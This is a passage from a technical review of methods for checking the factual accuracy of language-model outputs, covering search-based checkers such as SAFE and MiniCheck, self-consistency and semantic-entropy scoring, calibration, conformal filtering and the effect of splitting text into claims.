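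Almost all of the drop came from the 65 claims that annotators had labelled "not enough information". The checker got 49 of them right with the tiny collections but only 14 with the full snapshot. The tiny collections often held nothing on the subject of such a claim, while the full snapshot held related pages, and the judge based firm verdicts on them. Missing evidence explains very little of the drop. The search still found complete evidence for 109 of the 128 claims that had any, and the checker got 101 of those 128 right with either collection. In a two-label score, wrongly marking a "not enough information" claim "refuted" doesn't change the score, but wrongly marking it "supported" raises it. The size of the drop may not carry over to other checkers, because the model was small and the team had used the same claims while developing the system.

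With real-world claims, finding the evidence matters more. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested one model on 63 AVeriTeC claims. The model was right on 38.1% after a single search and 47.6% when it could ask for a second. Given the dataset's own evidence, it was right on 87.3%. That last figure probably overstates the model's ability, because AVeriTeC's evidence consists of annotators' notes, which sometimes state the conclusion explicitly. On 55 claims about climate, allowing a second search did not improve accuracy, which went from 60.0% to 56.4%.

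### SAFE and the claim of superhuman rating

Wikipedia covers too little for general questions, so many checkers search the web instead. The best known is SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). SAFE splits a response into claims, rewrites each one to make sense on its own, and drops those that are irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, a language model (GPT-3.5-turbo in the original, according to DailyAI) writes five Google queries, reading the results of each before writing the next. It then decides whether the results as a whole support the claim.

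SAFE runs the same number of searches for every claim, however easy. Its model reads only the search-result snippets, which Wan and colleagues found to average 24 words. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes a case in which the five searches returned much the same snippets, and SAFE wrongly accepted the claim that the film *City of God* had received 50 Academy Award nominations. A simpler checker that made one query and read the top five results carefully got this right and agreed with human labels more often overall.

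Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with human raters on about 16,000 claims. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reports that SAFE matched the human rating 72% of the time and was right in 76 of a sample of 100 disagreements. It also cost about a twentieth as much as the human raters. The researchers concluded that language-model agents can rate claims at a superhuman level.

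Wei and colleagues settled the 100 disagreements by labelling the claims themselves, using Google Search. The human ratings came from the 2023 FActScore study, whose annotators were right to mark a true claim as unsupported if Wikipedia omitted it, but the comparison would count that as a human error. Some of SAFE's 76 wins may therefore reflect its access to more evidence rather than better judgement. The sample also contains only disagreements, so it excludes any mistakes that SAFE and the annotators shared. SAFE's accuracy would be about 93% if the two were right whenever they agreed, and any shared mistakes would lower that figure.

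Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry's claims, objected to the word "superhuman". He suggested that it might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker", and compared its use here to calling the chess software of 1985 superhuman. This is a little harsh on the raters, who were freelancers with fact-checking experience, but his main point holds because the study did not compare SAFE with professional fact-checkers who were free to use any source.

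*FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) later tested SAFE on three datasets with human labels. Running on GPT-4o, a stronger model than it originally used, SAFE caught between 60% and 77% of the false claims. Some of its apparent misses may be errors in the labels. When Xie and colleagues examined 135 failures of their own checker on the same datasets, they attributed 44 to problems with the data, including "claims" that were only a name.

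### Small trained verifiers

Using a large language model to make 200 comparisons per biography is expensive. *MiniCheck* describes a verifier with 770 million parameters that reads one document and one claim and returns a score between 0 and 1. The claim counts as supported if the score is above 0.5. According to its developers, the verifier matched GPT-4's accuracy on a benchmark of ten human-labelled datasets at a four-hundredth of the cost. It did this without first splitting sentences into claims.

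Most of the innovation is in the training data. Existing examples were too easy because one sentence in the document was usually enough to check the claim. So for each fact, the developers had GPT-4 write two sentences that support it only when combined. For "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", the pair might be "Curie was born in the city where her father taught" and "Her father taught in Warsaw". GPT-4 then wrote a document containing both pieces of information as a supported example, and leaving one out made an unsupported example that looked almost identical. A second method started from real documents and deleted sentences one at a time. Together, the two methods produced about 14,000 examples, which the developers combined with 21,000 difficult ones from an existing dataset.

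With several documents, the verifier accepts a claim if any one of them supports it. This works when each true claim has its proof in a single document, as the developers found in the datasets they studied. But each extra document gives the verifier another chance to accept a false claim. If it wrongly accepts a false claim 2% of the time per document, and these errors are independent, it will accept the claim about 10% of the time after reading five. It also accepts a claim that one document supports, no matter how many others contradict it.

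### Skipping the search

Many claims are so well known that searching for evidence wastes money. FIRE, the checker built by Xie and colleagues, has the model either give a verdict or search again at each step. Using the inexpensive model GPT-4o-mini, it checked 559 claims for $0.34 in an hour and a quarter, while SAFE cost $3.36 and took over four hours, with similar accuracy. Forcing FIRE to search at least twice made it slightly worse. Without any searching, a version running on GPT-4o was clearly worse at detecting false claims on one dataset and slightly better on another, probably because the second contains mostly common knowledge.

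FaStfact makes this decision earlier, at the splitting stage. The model that extracts the claims also labels each one from memory as "supported", "non-supported", "irrelevant", "likely supported", "likely non-supported" or "unsure". The checker accepts the label without searching if it is one of the three definite ones and the model gave it a probability above a set threshold. The threshold guards against a model that labels every claim "supported", even when it gives that label a low probability.

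For the remaining claims, FaStfact downloads the full web pages behind the search results. These pages average about 7,000 words, so it picks out the parts most relevant to the claim and passes them to the judge. If the judge finds a claim unverifiable, FaStfact removes it from the list, which corrects some mistakes made during splitting.

Wan and colleagues compared the checkers on 400 annotated answers, using a score that combines precision with the number of claims. The average score was 0.792 from human labels, 0.780 from FaStfact, 0.899 from VeriScore and 0.960 from SAFE. FaStfact's close match to the human average is partly luck, because it scored too high on biographies (0.677 against 0.522) and too low on essays and advice (0.774 against 0.889), and these errors cancelled out. The annotators also appear to have corrected FaStfact's lists of claims instead of writing new ones, which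 would bring the human scores closer to FaStfact's. FaStfact used about a ninth as many tokens as SAFE.

Without a search, "supported" means only that the claim agrees with the checking model's memory. If the model that wrote the response and the model that checks it have learned the same misconception, the error passes. *SAGE* (2025) gives an example from an older model. When GPT-3.5 graded its own answers to a set of short questions without evidence, it estimated its accuracy at 0.81. With search results, the estimate fell to 0.64, very close to the 0.63 obtained from reference answers. Newer models contain more knowledge and may grade their own answers better, but a confidence threshold cannot catch a mistake made with high confidence.

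### Claims and passages that depend on one another

All the checkers above judge each claim separately, using only the passages retrieved for that claim. Treating claims as independent makes the work easy to divide up, but it wastes evidence. A passage retrieved for Curie's year of birth may also give her birthplace, yet the checker will not use it for the birthplace claim unless the search for that claim also finds it. FActScore also assumes that the passages do not conflict with one another.

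FactReasoner drops both assumptions. It treats every claim and every passage as a statement that may be true or false, and computes how probable each claim is given all the others. Claims start at 0.5. Passages start at 0.99, or lower if the source is less reliable. A language model then compares pairs of statements and estimates the probability p that one entails or contradicts the other. Each relation adds a factor to the calculation:

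- If a passage entails a claim, the factor is 1 − p when the passage is true and the claim false, and p in the other three cases.
- If a passage contradicts a claim, the factor is 1 − p when both are true, and p in the other three cases.

Marinescu and colleagues give an example with one claim and two passages. The first passage entails the claim with probability 0.8, and the second contradicts it with probability 0.9. If the claim is true, the first passage contributes 0.8 whether or not the passage itself is true. The second contributes 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.108. If the claim is false, the contributions are 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.206 and 0.9. Multiplying by the starting value of 0.5 gives

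claim true: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.108 = 0.0432

claim false: 0.5 × 0.206 × 0.9 = 0.0927

P(claim is true) = 0.0432 / (0.0432 + 0.0927) = 0.32

The claim fails because the contradiction is slightly stronger than the support. Under MiniCheck's rule, the first passage would have been enough to accept it, and FaStfact's judge would probably have labelled it "conflicting evidence". Marinescu and colleagues then add a third passage that contradicts the second but has no bearing on the claim. This weakens the second passage and raises the claim's probability to 0.59, enough to count as supported.

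The result is sensitive to numbers that nobody can measure precisely. If the second passage's source had a starting value of 0.5 instead of 0.99, the original two passages would give the claim a probability of 0.68, and it would pass. A claim that no passage mentions stays at 0.5, and FactReasoner calls it undecided and does not count it as supported.

On the 157 biographies, FactReasoner came close to the human precision of 0.62 by sharing evidence between claims, while its handling of conflicts contributed almost nothing. With a Llama model doing the comparisons, it estimated precision at 0.42 when it compared each claim only with that claim's own passages, and at 0.60 when it compared every claim with all the passages for that biography. The wider comparison also improved individual verdicts, from 0.71 to 0.83 on F1, a measure of agreement with the human labels that reaches 1 when they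 match completely. Adding the relations between passages changed neither the precision estimate nor F1, because most of the related passages repeated one another.

FActScore's own prompt reached a precision of 0.59 on the same biographies, almost as close to the human figure. Its F1 was only 0.73, so the closeness came partly from wrongly accepted claims offsetting wrongly rejected ones. On questions from a history forum, which have no human labels, FactReasoner's scores were in the same range as the other checkers'. FactReasoner also takes a lot of computation. A biography with 31 claims and three passages per claim can need almost 2,900 comparisons between claims and passages, and several thousand more if the passages are also compared with one another.

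### Research reports that need expert synthesis

AI systems now write research reports that draw on dozens of scientific papers, and a single sentence may summarise a whole field's findings. Checking that sentence against the paper it cites is not enough, because the paper may be out of date or disputed, and many sentences have no citation. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for such reports and a benchmark to test it on.

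The benchmark labels whole sentences instead of splitting them, which avoids splitting errors and makes the benchmark easier for future checkers to use. The checker can read the full report to work out what a sentence means. Each sentence is labeled supported, inconclusive or contradictory. If any part of a sentence is inconclusive or contradictory, the whole sentence gets that label.

Even experts found these sentences hard to judge. Huang and colleagues gave PhD-level specialists reports on questions from their own fields, with test sentences with known answers hidden among the rest. The experts judged 60.8% of the test sentences correctly. Four out of five test sentences contained a planted error or were otherwise unsupported, so an expert who rejected every one would have scored about 80%. At least about half of the experts' mistakes must therefore have been unsupported sentences that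 they accepted. They may well have done better on ordinary sentences, of which only about a quarter are unsupported.

Because a single round of expert labels was so unreliable, Huang and colleagues made the labels open to revision. When a checker disagrees with the current label, it submits its verdict and evidence. An expert compares these with the reasons on file and changes the label if the new case is stronger. The checker receives a score only after this review. After three rounds of audits, the labels were right on 90.9% of the hidden test sentences. The experts rejected most of the wrong verdicts that would have overturned a correct label. Their workload also fell, from 621 sentences at the start to 182 in the last round.

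Their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context and searches for relevant documents. It summarises each document, generates follow-up questions about details the summary may have left out, and searches again if the evidence is insufficient. For scoring, Huang and colleagues merged "inconclusive" and "contradictory" into one label. All the checkers in the table run on GPT-4.1.

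| Checker | Accuracy | Supported sentences it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% |

About 60% of the sentences in the test are supported, so a program that accepted every sentence would have beaten the first three checkers. Those three were designed for simple facts and search snippets, and when they find no matching snippet, they tend to label the sentence unsupported. GPT-Researcher, a report-writing agent that the team adapted for checking, makes the opposite mistake of accepting sentences because the sources are on the right topic.

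DeepFact-Eval's lead is large, but it was the challenger in two of the three audit rounds, so its own arguments helped determine the labels it was later scored against. The experts had the final say, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Its accuracy on other datasets is somewhat reassuring, at 84.6% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and 82.0% on Factcheck-Bench, a set of general ones. Huang and colleagues re-examined cases where the checker and the dataset disagreed, and estimate that the true figures are 94.7% and 93.0%. As with SAFE, checking only disagreements misses cases where both made the same mistake, so these estimates are probably somewhat high.

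Checking a sentence with DeepFact-Eval costs $1.16, so a report of 300 sentences costs about $350. Checking related sentences in groups of ten reduces the cost to 21 cents per sentence but lowers accuracy to 76.3%.

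## Scoring claims by the model's own uncertainty

Checking claims against outside evidence costs money, and for some subjects little evidence exists. Another family of methods tests whether the model that wrote a claim would write it again, which requires no outside source.

These methods rely on the tendency of invented details to vary from one answer to the next. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 the same question three times and getting three different dates, all wrong, even though the prompt requested an answer only if the model knew it. A model is more likely to give the same answer each time when the fact appeared often in its training data. Agreement between repeated answers is therefore some evidence that a claim is right.

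### Counting agreement between samples

The evaluator keeps the original response and sends the same prompt to the same model several more times, with some randomness in the choice of words so that the answers can differ. For each claim in the original, a small model trained to recognise entailment estimates the probability that each new response entails the claim. With m new responses, the score of a claim s is the average of these probabilities:

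c(s) = (1/m) Σ P(response j entails s)

For example, an answer might falsely claim that Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in medicine. Of ten new responses, three might repeat the mistake, six might say chemistry, and one might mention only the physics prize. If the entailment model returns 0.95 for each of the three and 0.02 for each of the other seven, the claim's score is (3 × 0.95 + 7 × 0.02) / 10, or 0.30. If all ten responses say that she was born in Warsaw, that claim scores about 0.95. An evaluator who flags every claim below 0.5 would catch the wrong prize without consulting an outside source.

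How to score a claim is less obvious when a new response doesn't mention it. Suppose two of ten responses repeat a detail and the other eight leave it out. The detail scores 0.2 if omissions count against it and 1.0 if they are ignored. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, compared both rules by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On biographies by Llama 3 8B, counting omissions gave 0.83 and ignoring them gave 0.64. Two other small models showed the same pattern. Counting omissions probably helps because a model rarely invents the same detail twice, so its other responses usually omit a false detail rather than contradict it. However, a true but minor detail also gets a low score if the model seldom includes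 it.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, avoid the problem of omissions by asking about each claim directly. They try to detect "confabulations", claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another run of the same prompt could produce a different answer.

A language model first turns each claim into one or more questions that the claim would answer. For the Curie claim, one might be "In which fields did Marie Curie win Nobel Prizes?" The model under test then answers each question three times, and the original claim counts as a fourth answer. An entailment check groups the four answers by meaning, and the question's score is the entropy of the groups, −Σ P(C) log P(C), where P(C) is the share of answers in group C. Huang's *DecMetrics* uses the same formula, with a different P(C),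 to detect repeated claims. The entropy is 0 if all four answers agree, 1.04 if two agree and the other two differ from them and from each other, and 1.39 if no two agree. The claim's final score is the average over its questions, and a high value suggests that the model made the claim up.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people with little written about them online. Entropy separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. That test was small, but they also ran a much larger one on questions with one-sentence answers. Across 30 combinations of model and task, the average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that treats every difference in wording as a difference in meaning.

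Grouping by meaning can also make consistent answers look uncertain. When a model dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service, some answers gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998, and the entailment check put them in separate groups.

### A comparison of the methods

Bouchard and colleagues compared many such methods on the same responses. They describe each method by three choices: whether to split the response into sentences or claims, how to score each piece, and how to combine the scores, usually by averaging. The five models they tested (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick) each wrote an original response and ten more for each of the 500 biography prompts and 400 science and geography prompts. The science and geography prompts ask for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains.

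They compared three main families of scorers for claims. *Claim-response entailment* is the average used in the Curie example. *Question-based* scorers work like Farquhar and colleagues' method. *Graph-based* scorers split the new responses as well as the original, pool all the distinct claims, and link each claim to every response that entails it. A claim scores highly if it is central to this network.

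| Scorer family | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography | Extra model calls per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-response entailment | 0.77 | 0.69 | 11 |
| Graph-based | 0.77 | 0.69 | 31 |
| Question-based | 0.63 | 0.57 | 176 |

The AUROC figures are averages over the five models, using the best scorer in each family. The call counts come from the paper's formulas, applied to a response of 25 claims.

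Graph-based scorers were slightly better at separating true claims from false ones in eight of the ten combinations of model and prompt set, but never by more than 0.009. On AUPRC, another measure of this ability, claim-response entailment came first in all ten. The similar results are unsurprising, because counting a claim's direct links in the graph amounts to counting the responses that entail it. Bouchard and colleagues therefore recommend claim-response entailment, the simpler method. They also found that using more than five new responses added almost nothing.

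Question-based scorers did badly partly because the claims were small. From "Katherine Ryan was an actor", a model might generate the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" She is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so the model can give a different correct answer each time and appear uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues had used larger claims, which are easier to turn into questions with one right answer.

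Even the best scorers often rank a false claim above a true one. In random pairs of one true and one false claim, this happens nearly a quarter of the time at an AUROC of 0.77 and almost a third of the time at 0.69. The lower figure may be due to how open-ended the science and geography prompts are. A model asked for some facts about a mountain can choose different true facts each time, and each then gets a low score.

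The scores are still good enough that deleting the lowest-scoring claims improves a response. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%.

### Whether the scores work as probabilities

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. A score is *calibrated* if it can be read as a probability, so that 90% of claims scoring 0.9 are true. The usual measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error*. The evaluator sorts claims into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the share of true claims in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of claims in its bin. If half the claims score 0.9 and 70% of those are true, while the other half score 0.5 and 50% of those are true, the error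 is (0.20 + 0) / 2, or 10 percentage points.

The same calculation works for whole responses. The confidence of a response is the average score of its claims, and the evaluator compares it with the share of its claims that are true. Zhang and colleagues did both calculations for seven open models, using GPT-4o with Wikipedia and Google Search to label the claims. These are their results for three of the models on biographies, with claims scored by agreement between samples:

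| Model | Error for claims | Error for whole responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.0 points | 5.6 points |
| Mistral 7B | 13.7 points | 8.5 points |
| Qwen2 7B | 10.9 points | 5.4 points |

Researchers have found that models can look well calibrated on whole responses and still be poorly calibrated on individual claims. Averaging explains at least part of this. Suppose every response has ten claims scored 0.9 and ten scored 0.5, and seven of each ten are true. The average score is 0.70 and 70% of the claims are true, so the calibration error for whole responses is zero. But the claims scored 0.9 are true 20 percentage points less often than their scores imply, and those scored 0.5 are true 20 points more often. A reader deciding whether to trust one sentence needs accurate scores for individual claims, which are less reliable than the scores for whole responses.

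An alternative to sampling is to ask the model to rate its confidence in each claim from 0 to 10. On biographies, the calibration error of these ratings was 44.5 points for Mistral 7B and 15.3 for a larger model in the same family. For Llama 3, it was 26.8 for the 8B version and 10.6 for the 70B version. The calibration error of sampling barely changed with model size. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone and reduced the error for Llama 3 8B to 4.1 points.

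These models date from 2023 and 2024, but the problem persists in newer ones. In Bouchard and colleagues' comparison, few claim scorers had an error below 10 points, and some graph-based scorers had errors above 60.

### Conformal filtering

Poorly calibrated scores can still support a guarantee if some labelled examples are available. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, use the scores only to decide which claims to delete first, and work out from the examples how many to delete. The user chooses an error budget α, the share of filtered responses that may still contain a false claim. The procedure has five steps:

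1. Collect n responses to prompts like those the system will face, split them into claims, and label each claim as true or false.
2. Score every claim, for example by counting how many of five new responses contain it.
3. For each response, find the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim is true. This lies just above the score of the highest-scoring false claim.
4. Sort the n thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
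5. In each new response, delete every claim that scores below this threshold and join the rest into a text.

In the Curie sentence, the false claim scored 0.30, so the threshold for that response is just above 0.30. With 99 labelled responses and an error budget of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the filter uses the 90th lowest threshold. If that threshold is 0.62, the filter deletes the claim about medicine. If the claim about her physics prize had scored 0.55, the filter would delete that too, even though it is true.

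The guarantee depends on the new response's lowest safe threshold, which is unknown. If the new prompt comes from the same source as the other 99, this threshold is equally likely to hold any of the 100 positions when all the thresholds are sorted together. In 90 of those positions, it is no higher than the threshold the filter uses, so the filter removes every false claim. The filtered response therefore has a 90% chance of containing no false claims, or slightly more if some thresholds tie.

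This argument holds even for random scores, but the filter would then have to delete far more true claims to meet the same guarantee.

### What the guarantee covers and what it costs

The 90% is an average over prompts like those in the labelled set, so the filter can do worse on some kinds of prompt if it does better on others. For example, if nine-tenths of prompts are about famous people and the rest are about obscure people, filtered responses could be free of errors 95% of the time for the first group and only 45% for the second, and the overall figure would still be 90%. The guarantee no longer holds if users start asking different kinds of questions.

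In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) found this kind of unevenness in more than 8,000 biographies written by GPT-3.5. When they grouped the biographies by how often people had viewed the subject's Wikipedia page, the standard filter missed its target for subjects with few views. Their version lets the threshold depend on features of the prompt, so that the guarantee holds within each group. It keeps more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones. But the scores were so weakly related to the truth that requiring no false claims would have meant deleting too much, so the main test allowed up to three per biography.

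The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of labelled examples, so a threshold chosen from one small set can fall short of it. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 responses in half, set the threshold on one half and tested it on the other. Across these splits, the share of error-free responses had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, partly because each test used only 25 responses.

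The main drawback is how many claims are deleted. About a quarter of GPT-4's biographies were free of errors at first, and raising that share to about 80% meant deleting around half of their claims. One biography of the political activist Zamfir Ralli-Arbore kept only his years of birth and death, nationality, occupation and the region he came from. Answers to ordinary search questions needed fewer deletions, and removing about a quarter of their claims raised the error-free share by 15 points.

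On medical questions, Cherian and colleagues found that a filter with a 10% error budget kept only 24% of claims when it scored them by how often they recurred. A learned combination of four scores raised this to 39%. The labels may have made the filter stricter than necessary, because GPT-3.5 marked a claim as true only if a reference answer supported it. True claims missing from that answer would count as errors and raise the threshold. The filter's guarantee therefore covers only agreement with the reference answers.

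Another remedy is to vary the allowed chance of error and tell the reader what it is. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee that the remaining claims were all correct required deleting nearly the whole answer. With a 63% guarantee, almost all of it could stay. The reader gets a usable answer and a warning that the chance of an error somewhere in it may be as high as 37%. Across the medical questions, this method kept at least 70% of the claims in most answers, with stated probabilities of being error-free between 50% and 85%.

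### Falsehoods that the model repeats

All of these scores compare a model with itself. If its training data contained a popular misconception, all ten new responses may repeat it. The false claim will then score close to 1, and semantic entropy will be 0 because every answer has the same meaning. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not detect errors of this kind.

Conformal filtering does not remove these errors selectively either. Its labelled examples will include some, but the filter still cannot distinguish a repeated falsehood from a well-known fact. If ten or more of the 99 labelled responses contain a false claim with the highest possible score, the 90th lowest threshold is above that score, and the filter deletes everything. If only five do, the threshold can be lower, but similar falsehoods in new responses will pass and use up part of the error budget. The guarantee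 holds in both cases.

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) shuffled the answer options for a medical exam question about a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B changed its answer when the order changed. Its instruction-tuned version always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. Asking again would expose the first model's uncertainty but make the second model's answer look more reliable.

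They then tested four common uncertainty scores on 16 models and three sets of multiple-choice questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of score and question set, the average score differed significantly between answers that stayed the same when the prompt changed and answers that did not. It differed significantly between correct and incorrect answers in only six combinations. They conclude that such scores detect consistency and not correctness, which is a little too strong because the scores did differ with correctness in those six. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, none of the four scores reliably separated correct from incorrect answers. The models were fairly small and old, and nobody has shown how common repeated errors are in long responses from current systems.

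Comparing answers with a second model can catch a falsehood that only one of them has learned. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, describes SAC3, which both rephrases the question and compares answers from different models. But models trained on much the same web pages may share the same falsehood, and then someone has to check the claim against outside evidence.

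## Whether splitting makes the verdicts more accurate

Most checkers split a text before checking it, on the assumption that a verifier makes fewer mistakes on several small claims than on one large statement. Researchers can test this by having the same verifier judge a statement whole and in parts, then comparing both verdicts with a known label. The results so far are mixed, and splitting has often made the verdicts less accurate.

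### The case for and the arithmetic against

The case for splitting is that a verifier may overlook a false part of a statement and accept the whole because the evidence confirms most of it. When Magomere and colleagues examined their own system's mistakes, they repeatedly found statements with several parts that the splitter had left whole and the verifier had accepted on partial evidence.

*MiniCheck* gives an example from a summary of a broadcast interview. The summary states that some airlines consider weather and labour problems to be beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the transcript, the speaker who disagrees does so only about labour and accepts the point about weather. A verifier could easily miss this error when checking the full sentence, but would be less likely to if it separately checked the claim that experts disagree that weather is beyond the airlines' control.

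The case against is that every extra check can go wrong. Suppose a true statement has five parts, and a verifier judges each part correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. If the statement passes only when all five parts pass, its chance of passing is

0.95⁵ = 0.77

The verifier misjudges one claim in 20 but rejects nearly one true statement in four. To pass 95% of true statements, it would have to judge 99% of claims correctly.

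The same rule catches most false statements. If one of the five parts is false, the statement passes only if the verifier wrongly accepts that part and correctly accepts the other four, which happens 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or 4%, of the time. The rule is therefore right about 77% of true statements and 96% of these false ones. The average of the two rates, called *balanced accuracy*, is about 87%, compared with 50% for guessing. A verifier that judged whole statements correctly 90% of the time, whether true or false, would do better without splitting.

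True statements fail less often than the calculation suggests because real errors overlap. If a search misses the only page about an obscure person, for example, all five claims may fail together. Errors also compound only when the claim verdicts are combined into a single verdict on the statement. In factual precision, one wrong verdict out of five moves the score by 20 points without affecting the other four. Most of the experiments below use a single verdict per statement, so they are only indirect evidence about factual precision.

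### An early test with eight verifiers

The 2024 paper "MiniCheck" tested splitting on its own benchmark of ten human-labelled datasets. It split the statements in nine of them, usually into two to four claims, and accepted a statement only if the document supported every claim. The tenth already consisted of small claims.

Splitting raised balanced accuracy for five of the eight verifiers and lowered it for three. GPT-4 went from 75.3% to 75.6%, while the cost of running it on the test set rose from $107 to $212. Among the others, the largest gain was 1.2 points and the largest loss was 3.3. MiniCheck's best small verifier lost 1.4 points, perhaps because its training had already taught it to check every fact in a sentence. Its developers advised against splitting until it clearly improved accuracy.

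Every verifier in this test received the relevant document, so the result covers only the judging step. The developers noted that a system may still need small claims to find the right documents.

### Length of text and strength of verifier

In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) tried to explain why earlier studies disagreed. They tested three splitting prompts against a baseline without splitting, using several verifiers and texts of different lengths. The table gives balanced accuracy for two of their datasets. AlignScore is an older and weaker verifier than MiniCheck. WiCE is the name of both a set of Wikipedia claims and the splitting prompt published with it.

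| Texts and verifier | Not split | VeriScore's prompt | WiCE's prompt | FActScore's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting helps weak verifiers and tends to hurt strong ones. The table supports the claim about strong verifiers better than the claim about weak ones. MiniCheck lost up to 9 points on short Wikipedia claims, while AlignScore gained at most 2 and stayed close to chance. GPT-4o mini, the strongest of the three, also gained 2 points with one of the prompts.

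These losses occurred even though the rule for combining verdicts was fairly lenient. Each claim received a score between 0 and 1, and the text passed if the harmonic mean of the scores was above 0.5. If four claims score 0.9 and a fifth scores 0.1, the mean is 0.35 and the text fails. With ten claims at 0.9 and one at 0.1, the mean is 0.52 and the text passes. A long text can therefore pass with a false claim in it, even after splitting.

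Their explanation is a trade-off. Let A(k) be the verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity k, which is k₀ before splitting and a smaller k₁ afterwards. Let e be the chance that retrieval spoils the check of the whole text, and E the combined chance that splitting or the repeated searches spoil the split one. The change in accuracy is

A(k₁) × (1 − E) − A(k₀) × (1 − e)

Suppose e is 5%. A weak verifier that judges 70% of whole texts and 90% of small claims correctly gains from splitting if E is below 26%. A strong verifier that judges 88% of whole texts and 92% of small claims correctly gains only if E is below about 9%. Hu and colleagues did not measure E, so the formula describes the trade-off but cannot predict the result for a new system.

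To test the effect of length directly, they then joined sentences from Microsoft Copilot answers into 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences and had GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of claims. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. At every length, the best number of claims was no higher than the number of sentences. FActScore splits text much more finely, into more than four claims per sentence.

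Poor splits caused some of the loss in accuracy, as with medical answers. FActScore's prompt mainly produced redundant claims, while VeriScore's mainly left claims out. When Hu and colleagues had a language model find the faults in each split and revise it, the result for FActScore's prompt on the ChatGPT answers with GPT-4o mini rose from 57.9% to 67.0%. That was still less than 2 points better than not splitting.

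### Evidence for each part

If a statement is split into claims but the verifier receives the same articles for every claim, it still has to find the relevant sentence each time. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They split 399 complex rumours, posted on Twitter during breaking news, into 1,169 claims. Annotators labelled each claim as true, false or unverified, and marked the few sentences in contemporary news articles that justified the label.

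A language model, Qwen3-14B, then judged whether each rumour was true or false. In some tests, it also received the annotators' labels for the parts. The results are in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false rumours.

| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts with all the evidence repeated, and their labels | 0.587 |
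| Parts with their own evidence, and their labels | 0.627 |
| Parts with all the evidence repeated, no labels | 0.581 |
| Parts with their own evidence, no labels | 0.549 |

Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting helps when each part comes with its own evidence and a reliable label. The label seems to be essential, because without it, giving each part its own evidence produced a lower score than not splitting. A real checker, however, does not start out knowing which parts are true. Even with all the labels, the model scored only 0.627, so either it often combined the parts badly or the labels of the parts did not always fit the label of the whole rumour.

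When Qwen predicted the labels itself, the score averaged 0.596 with separate evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. Separate evidence therefore limited the damage from wrong labels. However, a person had selected that evidence, and an automatic search would probably do worse. On MMM-Fact, a general fact-checking dataset, splitting with repeated evidence and no labels lowered macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. On a set of claims about COVID-19, the drop was about one point, too small to distinguish from chance.

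### Matching the claim to the verifier

If verifiers differ in how much information they can check at once, the best claim size should depend on the verifier. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, using the human-checked claims from the FActScore study. They started with claims containing one piece of information each and repeatedly merged them in pairs to make statements with 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces. They also split the original claims into fragments, some of them trivial.

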